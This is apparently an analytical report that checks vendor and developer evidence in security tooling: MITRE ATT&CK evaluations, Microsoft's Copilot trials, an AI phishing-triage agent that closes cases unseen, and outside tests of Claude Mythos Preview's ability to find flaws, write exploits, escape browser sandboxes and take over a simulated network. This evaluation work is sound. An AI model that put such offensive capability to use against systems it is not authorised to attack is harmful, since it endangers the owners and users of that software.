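| 2022 | Wizard Spider and Sandworm | 30 |
| 2023 | Turla | 29 to 31 (sources differ) |
| 2024 | LockBit, CL0P and North Korean groups | 19 |
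| 2025 | Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda | 11 |

Vendors had commercial reasons to enter the tests. A good result made effective advertising, and Forrester's *How I Apply Third-Party Lab Results In My Security Operations Research* says the firm had required vendors to participate to be included in its comparison of EDR products.

Microsoft withdrew from MITRE's public tests in June 2025, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, praised the tests and said that Microsoft wanted to concentrate on its internal security programme and on new products. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks also gave product development as their reason. Palo Alto Networks added that its product had achieved 100% technique-level detection in the previous two rounds, without delays or configuration changes, and that it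 would continue to take part in other independent tests.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) collected other explanations for the withdrawals. Clancy agreed that taking part required a lot of staff time. He also conceded that MITRE had perhaps gone too far in trying to make each test harder than the last, and that it had let an annual planning forum with vendors lapse. Vishal Santharam of ManageEngine, which planned to enter in 2026, cited the counting of alerts and the addition of cloud systems.

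Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, said MITRE's tests had turned into "vendor theater", with companies spending heavily on publicity instead of better security. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck called them a distraction from building better products. CrowdStrike stayed in the 2025 round and advertised its results.

The vendors and their critics may both be right. If a test takes months of work and mostly produces publicity, a company with a perfect result to advertise gains little by entering again and risks a worse result in a harder test. No outsider can tell whether any of the three expected to do badly, although Palo Alto Networks' earlier results make it less likely that it did. The reason matters less to buyers than the lack of results from three of the largest vendors for attacks on cloud systems, which MITRE included for the first time in 2025.

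### The 2025 round

MITRE (2025) said it had shifted the emphasis towards blocking attacks and alerts that analysts could act on. The attackers now also exploited cloud services and stolen identities, and carried out reconnaissance, the information gathering that precedes a break-in. According to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, MITRE also included computers that did not run the vendors' software, as might happen with a contractor's laptop, and many products struggled with them.

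One of the seven protection tests consisted entirely of harmless activity, so products should have blocked nothing. Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it. A product that flags everything could do very well in the early rounds but would fail this test. MITRE had to discard another protection test for all vendors because an administrator's legitimate work was too hard to distinguish from the attack. UEBA products also have trouble distinguishing administrators' legitimate work from attacks.

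MITRE also changed the grades. Sophos explains that a substep without an alert now counts as "None", even though the product may have recorded it. Readers therefore can't calculate a figure like Falcon's 87% from the new grades.

Several vendors again reported 100% detection. Sophos had an alert for every substep, and CrowdStrike (2025) claimed 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives. But Forrester reports that CrowdStrike's product raised only a handful of alerts in each scenario, while Sophos's raised hundreds. Analysts would therefore have had very different experiences with the two products, although Sophos's console may hide some of the less urgent alerts.

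SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) cites a 2024 view from Forrester's Allie Mellen that a vendor claiming 100% has probably shown only the favourable parts of the results, used settings that would be unrealistic for a customer, or treated the test as a contest instead of a chance to learn. CrowdStrike's new claim is better supported than its 2021 claim, since it includes false positives and refers to detailed, technique-level alerts. But the caption to its detection coverage chart states that the figures apply "after all execution runs were completed", so a reader can't tell from the chart whether any detections depended on a second attempt.

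IT-Administrator recounted the raw data more strictly. It accepted only alerts with the two highest grades, tactic and technique, and excluded any that followed a configuration change. The attacks had 90 substeps in total:

| Strict count | Substeps detected |
|---|---|
| Top three products | 89 or 90 of 90 |
| Median product | 33 of 90 |
| Lowest product | 10 of 90 |

The top three also raised no false alarms, so a near-perfect result was possible without generous counting or changes during the test. That is a point in the vendors' favour, although the recount can't rule out special settings chosen beforehand. The recount also shows that the other vendors' scores depend heavily on the counting method, since Techzine, apparently using a looser standard, put the average at almost 100%.

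A total can also hide a serious weakness. One product detected 23 of the 28 substeps in the attack modelled on Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group. It detected none of the 62 substeps in the other attack, which was modelled on the criminal group Scattered Spider and carried out largely through cloud services and stolen identities. A company that keeps most of its data in the cloud would learn very little from the product's combined score of 23 out of 90.

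The recount found 40 false alarms across all the products. One of the better detectors raised 12 of them, and two below-average detectors raised nine each, so products that missed more attacks did not always raise fewer false alarms. These counts are not false positive rates. Martin Zugec of the security vendor Bitdefender compared the harmless actions in the test to "booby traps" and noted that they capture only some of the possible false alarms.

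### New tests and different rules for publishing

MITRE has tried to win vendors back. Clancy promised to revive the planning forum for 2026, and in February 2026 MITRE set up an advisory council to help sustain the ATT&CK programme. In May, Field Effect (2026), which monitors customers' systems for a fee, announced that it would take part in the 2026 evaluations without adjusting its service to the scenario. It also said that in 2024 it had detected "100% of attack steps". MITRE published the 2025 enterprise results in December 2025 and does not appear to have published the 2026 results yet.

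Some of the same vendors have joined a competing programme. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that SE Labs, which had tested Cylance's product, announced the programme, PIVOT, on September 15, 2026. The participants include Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks. Testing began in July and should end in October, and results are due in January 2027.

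PIVOT might settle part of the argument over steps and substeps. SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics* says that the programme will measure how far an attacker gets and what defenders can understand afterwards, instead of just counting alerts. A product that raises 60 alerts while the attacker steals the data would have a higher count than one that raises two and stops the attacker at the first computer, but most buyers would prefer the second. SE Labs also plans to test for false positives, so that a product can't do well only by blocking everything.

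Solicitors Journal's *Major cyber security vendors support new testing model* (2026) reports that SE Labs, unlike MITRE, will publish a ranking. It will give the underlying evidence to analysts at Gartner and Forrester, who can add their own interpretation. Vendors will see findings before publication so they can point out mistakes, though it would be a problem if they could also withdraw a bad result. As with MITRE, vendors decide whether to enter, so the ranking will cover only those that do.

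In a test that began in May 2026, the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives (2026) exposed 14 products to 50 attack scenarios. Eleven reached the required combined score of 92% and became "Certified Leaders". The laboratory named these eleven in its announcement but not the other three, explaining only that this follows its methodology.

A buyer can't tell whether a product absent from that list failed or never entered. CrowdStrike, Microsoft, SentinelOne and Sophos are all absent. The buyer also can't tell whether the missing three scored 91% or 40%. MITRE, by contrast, publishes every participant's grades, including those of the product that detected 10 of 90 substeps in the strict recount.

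Under the Austrian rule, a vendor that is unsure of its product may agree to a test because failure will stay private, and may then fix what the test reveals. This is a practical argument for the rule, though the announcement doesn't give it. MITRE's full disclosure may have discouraged such vendors, but its tests also became harder and more expensive to enter, so the fall in participation doesn't prove that disclosure was the cause.

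IT-Administrator advises buyers to require that a vendor has taken part in an independent test within the past three years, without insisting on a particular laboratory or result. Under AV-Comparatives' rule, the public list includes only products that passed, so for any other product the buyer has to ask the vendor whether it took part and request the full result.

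## Security copilots and automated analysts: trials run by the seller

MITRE's tests stop at the alerts a product raises, but analysts in a SOC must then work out what each alert means. Since 2023, sellers have offered tools based on large language models to help with this work or take it over. Microsoft tested its own tools in randomised trials, a better method than SIEM or UEBA sellers usually used. But Microsoft also chose the tasks and what to measure, which was mostly how quickly and accurately people handled prepared cases.

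### From suggestions to decisions

Suppose the login rule described earlier raises an alert after ten failed logins and then a successful one from a new country. An analyst working alone would search the logs for the account's other activity, look up the network address and perhaps ask whether the employee is travelling. A security copilot collects the related records, summarises them and proposes a next step, such as a search query or a verdict of "probably a stolen password". The analyst decides whether to accept it.

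An "AI SOC agent" goes through the same steps without waiting for requests, and it may act on its own verdict. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, for example, examines emails that employees reported as suspicious and closes the cases it judges harmless, so no analyst reads them. This saves more time than a summary does, but it removes the analyst who might have noticed a mistake.

### What random assignment added

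Before its trials, Microsoft advertised that preview customers could save "up to 40 percent" of their analysts' time on basic tasks. Such figures have the same weakness as the customer stories that SIEM vendors publish. Companies that try a product early may have bigger budgets or better analysts than others, and nobody knows how they would have done without it.

In a randomised trial, people are assigned at random to work with or without the tool. Both groups then have roughly the same mix of skill, so a large difference in results is probably due to the tool. Whoever prepares the cases knows the right answers and can count the mistakes, which a UEBA customer can't do with its own logs.

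Random assignment can't make a trial's tasks realistic or its outcome important. Ben Edelman worked on the trials in Microsoft's Office of the Chief Economist. In his slides, *Selected Copilot Experiments* (2024), he called field experiments, which study people in their ordinary work, the "gold standard". He gave privacy and the difficulty of measurement as reasons for using a laboratory instead.

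### Security Copilot in the laboratory

Microsoft put Security Copilot, its assistant for security analysts, on general sale in April 2024. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial with 149 novices and 147 security professionals. Everyone used Microsoft's Defender software to investigate a simulated ransomware attack and email fraud, and a randomly chosen half also had Copilot. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about the attackers' scripts, the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary of what had happened.

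| Average result | Professionals without Copilot | Professionals with Copilot | Novices without Copilot | Novices with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice score, out of 15 | 9.07 | 9.74 | 7.15 | 9.67 |
| Key facts in the summary, out of 15 | 4.67 | 6.95 | 5.89 | 10.61 |
| Time saved at equal accuracy | | 23% | | 26% |

Novices gained enough from Copilot to score higher on the questions than professionals did without it. Professionals gained 7%, with a p-value of 0.04, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time if Copilot had no effect. Edelman and colleagues didn't report confidence intervals, but working back from the p-value gives a 95% interval for the professionals' gain of almost zero to about 1.3 points out of 15. Professionals clearly improved on only one of the three multiple-choice tasks, script analysis.

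The summaries show larger effects but are harder to interpret. Participants could paste in the summary that Copilot had written, so the score partly measures Copilot's writing rather than the analyst's understanding. The language model that graded the summaries wasn't instructed to look for unfounded claims, so invented details didn't lower the score. Oddly, novices without Copilot included more key facts than professionals without it. Perhaps the professionals left out facts they considered unimportant, in which case more facts need not mean a better summary.

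Edelman and colleagues acknowledged other limits. They had matched the tasks closely to Copilot's abilities, and wrote that real work would not match them as well. They also gave the professionals none of their usual tools, which may have made Copilot look more useful than it would be in an equipped SOC. The novices judged their own time savings poorly. Those with Copilot estimated that it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the control group had taken only five minutes longer, partly because many of its members had given up.

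Both test cases were simulated attacks, and the participants knew there was something to investigate. The trial therefore couldn't measure whether Copilot helps analysts notice an attack among thousands of harmless alerts, or how often it leads them to dismiss a real attack.

Microsoft then ran similar trials with administrators who manage accounts and devices, using tasks that did not include finding attackers. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, recruited 182 freelancers and analysed the results of the 181 who completed the tasks satisfactorily. Those with Copilot scored 6.97 out of 11, about 35% higher than the control group's 5.18, and needed about 30% less time for the same accuracy. Both groups could use other tools, and a quarter of the control group reported using AI, mostly ChatGPT. This made an advantage for Copilot harder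 to show, but it made the comparison more useful to a buyer whose staff already have a chatbot. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, tested an agent that helps manage the rules for who may log in. Among 162 administrators, it raised accuracy by 48% and cut the time needed by 43%.

### Faster decisions in customers' own SOCs

In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) studied real incidents instead of prepared ones. They estimated that the average time 89 Copilot adopters took to resolve security incidents was 30.13% shorter in the third month (p = 0.0487). Because this p-value is so close to 0.05, the 95% interval must run from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half or more. The changes in the first two months were not statistically significant.

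These customers had chosen to adopt Copilot, so the study lacks the random assignment that was the main strength of the laboratory trials. A company that buys a new tool may also be hiring analysts or repairing its detection rules. Bono and colleagues acknowledged that they could not establish that Copilot caused the reduction because of such unobserved factors.

Resolution time is also a weak measure of security. An analyst who wrongly dismisses an attack after two minutes lowers the average, while one who spends a day tracing an intruder raises it. *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) adds a measure closer to accuracy, the probability that somebody later reopens a closed incident. This probability was 68.44% lower with Copilot, but without the researchers' data filtering the reduction was only 18.90% and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.137). Even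 a reliable drop would be ambiguous, because an incident stays closed and counts as a success if nobody notices the attack.

The time analysts save can still improve security if they spend it on alerts they would otherwise have ignored. But a company may instead employ fewer analysts, which saves money and leaves security unchanged. When Microsoft (2024) announced Copilot's release, it described its first trials as measurements of productivity, yet concluded from them that everyone could "make gains in security". To test for such a gain, researchers could randomly assign security operations centers to work with or without Copilot, have red teams attack them, and count how many attacks each group stopped.

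### An agent that closes cases itself

The Phishing Triage Agent's trial comes closer to measuring security, because it counted malicious emails that people missed. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, gave 167 outside analysts 25 emails each to classify as malicious or not. The emails came from a pool of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The analysts worked under one of three conditions:

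- 52 saw the emails in random order, without the agent.
- 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation with each email, and the emails it had flagged came first.
- 59 saw the emails in the agent's order but didn't know that an agent was involved.

Bono calculated that analysts with the agent correctly identified 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. The calculation assumes that they reviewed only the flagged emails, as the product's customers do, although in the trial they reviewed every email. It also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, because it classified all 93 emails correctly. But only 11 of those emails were malicious, and by the rule of three, a detector that misses none of 11 could still have a true miss rate of about a quarter. Bono reports that on larger samples, Microsoft measured both precision and detection rate at close to 80%. With those rates, the factor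 falls from 6.5 to 5.0, or to 3.1 if 20% of the emails are malicious instead of 12%.

Bono planted some false verdicts to learn how people react to mistakes. When the agent called a harmless email malicious, the analysts who saw its verdict agreed 54% of the time, not much more often than the control group made the same mistake (48%). But when the agent called a malicious email harmless, they missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group.

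Bono concluded that there was little point in showing analysts the emails that the agent had cleared, since they would mostly agree with it. The trial's own rates suggest that the point isn't so small. Suppose there are 100 malicious emails and the agent misses 20 of them:

| Who reviews the emails | Malicious emails found |
|---|---|
| Analysts without the agent review everything | 79 |
| Analysts with the agent review only what it flags | 70 |
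| Analysts with the agent review everything | about 81 |

In the last row, the analysts find the same 70 and then 54% of the 20 that the agent missed. If a company receives 1,000 reports and 120 are malicious, the agent clears about 880, including 24 malicious ones. Reading all 880 at two minutes each would take analysts nearly 30 hours and catch about 13 of those 24. Some companies would consider that worthwhile and others wouldn't. Having people check a random sample of the cleared emails every month, without seeing the agent's verdict, would take less time and at least show how many the agent is missing.

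Bono found no statistically significant difference between the 79 and the 70, and inferred that the agent improved efficiency without reducing protection. His results are too imprecise to support that inference. After he adjusted for experience, the estimated loss was 4 percentage points (p = 0.497), which implies a 95% interval from roughly 15 points worse to 8 points better. That interval is too wide to settle one of his research questions, which was whether the detection rate would stay within a narrow band, such as 3 points either way.

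The headline measure would not reveal such a loss. Bono's formula for the analysts who have the agent amounts to

malicious emails found per minute = (agent's precision × share of its correct flags that analysts confirm) / average minutes per flagged email

The formula does not include the agent's detection rate, so an agent that missed half of the malicious emails would get the same score as one that missed none, as long as its flags were equally precise and took equally long to check. Bono gave detection rates separately, but the paper covers only emails that an employee had reported. A phishing email that fooled everyone who received it would therefore not be in the sample.

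### How the trials became advertisements

The papers contain most of the caveats a reader needs. In Microsoft's e-book for customers, Microsoft's *Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense*, most of them are missing:

| Claim in the e-book | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Analysts detect malicious emails up to "550% faster" | 6.5 times as many per minute of work, if the agent is never wrong; analysts spent 53% longer on each malicious email |
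| Copilot's summaries ensured that "critical details were not missed" | Professionals' summaries contained about 7 of 15 key facts |
| Up to 204% more accurate at spotting missing login policies | One of four tasks; 48% overall |
| Incident resolution time fell by 30% | An estimate for the third month, from customers who chose to adopt |
| Incidents are 68.44% less likely to be reopened | 18.90% without filtering, and not statistically significant |

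The claim about critical details is false, because professionals using Copilot still left out more than half of the facts that Microsoft's experts had listed as key. The other claims are based on real results but omit the conditions that produced them. The e-book's one figure about breaches is a reduction of up to 75% in "breach-related cost exposure" with the wider Defender suite. That figure comes from a financial model that Microsoft commissioned from Forrester Consulting, based on customer interviews and a fictional retailer with 10,000 employees.

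Resellers simplified the results further. Cutec's *Microsoft Copilot for Security* advertises that defenders with Copilot are "49% more accurate and 39% faster". Both figures match the professionals' results for writing summaries, where the 49% is based on key facts rather than correct answers. Across the whole trial, professionals were 7% more accurate and 22% or 23% faster (the paper gives both figures).

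### A sponsored study, an outside one and the benchmarks

In October 2025, Dropzone AI, which sells an agent that investigates alerts, released a study with the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit with corporate members. The company called it the first large independent study of AI in SOCs (Dropzone AI, 2025). Its design resembles Microsoft's. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), 148 SOC and incident response staff each investigated two simulated alerts, one about access to stored files and one about failed logins. A randomly chosen group used Dropzone's agent, and the rest used standard tools from Amazon and Microsoft.

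| Scenario | Accuracy with Dropzone | Accuracy without | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to stored files | 97% | 86% | 45% |
| Failed logins | 85% | 81% | 61% |

The summary page for the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) gives the improvement in accuracy as 22–29%, but the differences in the table are 11 and 4 percentage points, or 13% and 5% in relative terms. The alliance may have used another measure for its headline, but a buyer who sees only "22–29% higher accuracy" will expect a much larger gap than 85% against 81%.

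The study's independence depends on more than who analysed the data. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the alliance's own analysts did so, and that Dropzone, a corporate member supporting the project, did not influence the content or findings. This is a real safeguard, but it would be stronger with a statement of who chose the scenarios and whether Dropzone could have stopped an unfavourable report. Sources also describe the study's origin differently. Dropzone AI's download page, *Beyond the Hype*, promises "No vendor spin". The press release from the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) presents the report as coming from both the alliance and Dropzone, and Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn’t* calls it a study "by Dropzone".

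The scenarios have the same problem as MITRE's early rounds. The study dealt with escalated alerts, where a person has to confirm a finding that something is malicious, so it couldn't measure how well the agent handles the far more numerous harmless alerts, or how many alerts about real attacks it would wrongly close.

Researchers with no product to sell have begun to study such tools over longer periods. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, spent more than a year in a SOC, where they built an AI companion for handling tickets and changed it in response to the analysts' daily work. They found that the more analysts shaped the companion's behaviour, the more comfortable they became trusting its output, and that productivity improved. A year of real work is much better evidence of whether people will use a tool than two hours in a laboratory. But the researchers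 were assessing their own tool, and analysts who already trusted the companion may have been more willing to spend time shaping it. Trust is also only desirable if the output is reliable. The analysts in Bono's trial who missed 46% of the wrongly cleared emails probably trusted the agent too much.

Security vendors have also helped build public benchmarks for the models behind these tools. Microsoft built ExCyTIn-Bench, in which a model answers questions about simulated attacks by searching logs. Meta and CrowdStrike built CyberSOCEval, which tests how well a model analyses malware and interprets reports about attackers. Outsiders can run both benchmarks on new models, which is an advantage over a company's private trial. They need to do so because newer models have replaced those scored in 2025. Both benchmarks start from material that somebody has already judged worth analysing. A high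 score is therefore weak evidence of precision in a SOC where one alert in 10,000 belongs to a successful attack.

### Agent washing

By 2025, so many products had "agent" in their names that Gartner (2025) accused vendors of "agent washing". It defined this as rebranding existing products, such as chatbots, AI assistants and software that automates routine office tasks, "without substantial agentic capabilities". It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling agentic AI were real. The charge covered all business software, but the SIEM market had already been through this kind of category relabelling several times.

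The charge is plausible, but nobody outside Gartner can check the number. The press release doesn't name the 130 vendors, explain how Gartner counted them, or define "substantial". Buyers therefore can't check whether a vendor was counted, and a vendor that Gartner left out can't show that it meets the criteria. ITPro reported the figure as 130 real products rather than vendors, though one vendor may sell several products.

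Gartner also has an interest, because it sells advice on which categories to buy. In the same press release, it predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, directed clients to a report on avoiding failure with agentic AI, and advertised its conferences. Two months later, Gartner (2025) warned software executives that they had three to six months to set a strategy for agents or risk falling behind. Both the prediction and the warning could be right, since most products in a promising category can be bad, but Gartner can sell advice to clients who worry about missing out and to those who worry about being fooled.

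Gartner's forecasts also show how loosely the market uses the word "agentic". In June 2025, Gartner predicted that 33% of business applications would include "agentic AI" by 2028. In August, it predicted that 40% would include "task-specific AI agents" by the end of 2026. If the two terms mean the same thing, Gartner brought its forecast forward by at least a year in two months. If they don't, a product can contain an AI agent without being agentic, and a vendor may reasonably be unsure which label applies to its product.

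An agent chooses its next step according to what it has found so far, whereas the scripts that security teams have long used, known as playbooks, follow steps and branches that people write in advance. For the login alert, a playbook might look up the network address, check whether it belongs to the company's VPN and close the alert if it does, without involving an analyst. Gartner (2025) describes fully autonomous agents as "goal driven AI tools that do not require human oversight". "Goal driven" is the more useful part of that description for distinguishing agents from playbooks, because playbooks don't require human oversight either.

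A buyer can test for this difference by taking 20 alerts that the product handles well and removing the usual source of evidence from each. In the login case, the buyer could remove the VPN records but leave an email in which the employee mentions a trip abroad. The buyer then reads the record of what the product did. A playbook will run the same searches and stop, or close the alert for a bad reason. An agent should look elsewhere and find the email.

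A product that passes this test can fairly be called an agent, but it may not be worth buying. In Bono's headline result, 83% of the gain came from sparing analysts the emails that the agent had judged harmless, and any equally accurate filter would have spared them just as many. Gartner advised companies to use agents for tasks that require decisions and ordinary automation for routine work. A playbook that closes the VPN alerts as accurately as an agent is also easier to check, because it does the same thing every time.

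## Claude Mythos Preview: a developer's claim about hacking ability, checked from outside

The sellers in the earlier episodes said their products would stop attackers. In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic said its new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at attacking software that the public should not have it yet. Anthropic also withheld most of its evidence, which consisted of unfixed flaws in other people's programs. Outsiders have since checked parts of the claim, and their results vary by the ability they examined.

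### What Anthropic claimed and published

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Many people who can find vulnerabilities can't write exploits for them. Anthropic claimed its model was very good at both.

Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, nearly always without human help after the first instruction. The company's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), put the number of serious flaws in the thousands and said AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting them.

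| Claim | Published evidence | What outsiders could check in April |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds flaws that people and tools had missed | Accounts of a few repaired flaws, the oldest 27 years old | Those flaws and their repairs |
| It has found thousands of serious flaws | Contractors' review of 198 reports | Almost nothing |
| It writes exploits far better than the previous model | 181 working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws, compared with two | The flaws, but not the attempts |

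The 27-year-old flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found it took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Another flaw had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. These cases are good evidence that the model can find what others overlooked, since it can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had discovered. But Anthropic picked them, and an old flaw isn't necessarily dangerous. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit.

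Carlini and colleagues tested exploit writing on flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, had already fixed. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the model had an easier job than in real life because sandboxing, which limits the damage a hijacked program can do, was off. The objection is fair for the Firefox figure, which also covers only one component of the browser. Carlini and colleagues also described an exploit that combined four flaws and escaped a browser's sandboxes, but outsiders could not examine it.

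The figure of thousands was partly an extrapolation. Security contractors working for Anthropic reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the remaining reports were similar, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

### What secrecy protected and what it hid

When Anthropic made its claim, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws. By convention, researchers report a flaw privately to the software's developer and wait about 90 days before publishing it, because attackers could use a published flaw that nobody has repaired. Anthropic followed this convention and, for similar reasons, gave the model only to the members of Project Glasswing: launch partners including CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, and more than 40 other organisations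 that maintain important software.

Both decisions are easy to defend, because openness could have done serious harm if the claim was true. But they prevented outsiders from running the model or examining most of its findings, and Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". About a week after the launch, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counted 40 public vulnerability records that credited Anthropic's researchers, only one of which mentioned Glasswing.

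In the polemic *Anthropic Mythos as Valuable as a Firehose in a Blizzard* (flyingpenguin, 2026), the security writer Davi Ottenheimer complained that Anthropic had presented the model as so capable that checking the claim would be dangerous. The capability claim is still falsifiable in Herley's sense, because many possible observations would refute it, but only Anthropic and the organisations it gives access to can make most of them. CrowdStrike's licence terms similarly restricted tests of Falcon, with much less justification.

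Carlini and colleagues offered a partial remedy by publishing hashes of the documents that describe some of the withheld flaws. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the document existed in April and has not changed since. The hash can't show whether the flaw is serious or how many mistaken reports Anthropic left out. Anthropic also promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected developer, which sets no deadline for flaws it has not yet reported.

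The safety argument also applies to only some of the missing information, because details of an unrepaired flaw would help an attacker but the number of reports that turned out to be wrong would not. Anthropic could have published a full count in April, as it did in May.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, depends on developers for access to unreleased models but designs its own tests. In one of them, called The Last Ones, a model attacks a simulated company network. It starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours.

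The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The last column, calculated from the counts, gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with each result:

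| Model | Attempts that reached the end | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

Each model made only ten attempts, so luck could explain much of the difference. A model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and in six or more about as often. The counts alone therefore can't establish that the newer version was better than the April version or GPT-5.5 (p = 0.37 for each comparison).

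Other results make an improvement more likely. The newer version was also the first model to finish a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. The average number of steps completed is more informative, because an attempt that fails at step 30 counts for more than one that fails at step 5. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

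The averages describe only one network, which the institute said was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the models were not penalized for setting off alerts. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. But the test may have understated the model's ability, because the institute limited how much text the model could process in each attempt, and its results were still improving at the limit.

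### False alarms and smaller models

Ottenheimer also complained that Anthropic's technical document about the model, some 250 pages long, had adjectives where he expected a table of correct and incorrect detections. Carlini and colleagues had a partial answer. Most of the flaws they described involve errors in how a program handles memory, and an automatic tool can reliably confirm that such an error exists, though not that it matters. When Opus 4.6 reported 112 flaws in Firefox, all of them proved real.

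*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update, gives a fuller count. Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had reviewed 1,752 of these. They judged that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were of high or critical severity.

Anthropic calls the 90.6% a "true positive rate", which normally means the detection rate, but the figure is the precision. Nobody knows how many flaws the model missed. The May results also weaken the April extrapolation. Only 69% of the 1,587 real flaws remained high or critical after review, so the reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity ratings on at most 69% of them, compared with 89% in April. Still, if the unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones, the total is nearly 3,900 serious flaws,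 which is consistent with "thousands".

Other critics asked whether finding these flaws required such a powerful model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort isolated the relevant code for several flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models with some explanation. All eight models found a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, and one worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw. Fort concluded that the surrounding system matters more than the model. This is also the sales argument of AISLE, the company he founded, which sells a competing system for finding vulnerabilities. He acknowledged that his experiments did not show that small models could find and exploit such flaws on their own.

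After a reader challenged the test, Fort also gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. They had flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs, but also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18, as a commenter noted in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*. At that rate, a scan of 10,000 functions without flaws would produce about 6,700 false alarms. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because the repaired function closely resembles the flawed one and Fort thought his prompt had encouraged the models to look for flaws. One model made no mistakes on either version but failed a simpler test.

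*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a reply to the sceptics, objects that the small models succeeded only with very detailed context. Fort answered that a well-designed search program would narrow down the code before asking a model about it. Anthropic's own setup did some of this narrowing by having the model rank the files in a project and then assigning each copy of the model to one file, though a whole file leaves much more to search than a single function.

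The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* concluded that such experiments cast doubt on whether the model's abilities are exclusive to it, but not on its overall performance. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), Venables, a security executive, said that companies without access to Mythos could find "a ton of vulnerabilities" with models already on sale. Anthropic conceded in May that many public models could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

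### What the maintainers received

The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos Preview. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, rated the vulnerability low severity and saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

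If Anthropic's average of 90.6% applied to curl, the chance that at most one of the five findings would be a real vulnerability is less than 1 in 2,000. The average therefore probably does not apply. The likely reason is that curl had few vulnerabilities left to find, since earlier AI tools had already scanned it. The curl findings may also have had less review than those in Anthropic's count.

Other recipients were more impressed. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs with the model and considered its false positive rate better than human testers'. These organisations know their own code, but Anthropic gave its partners early access and free use, and it chose which results to quote.

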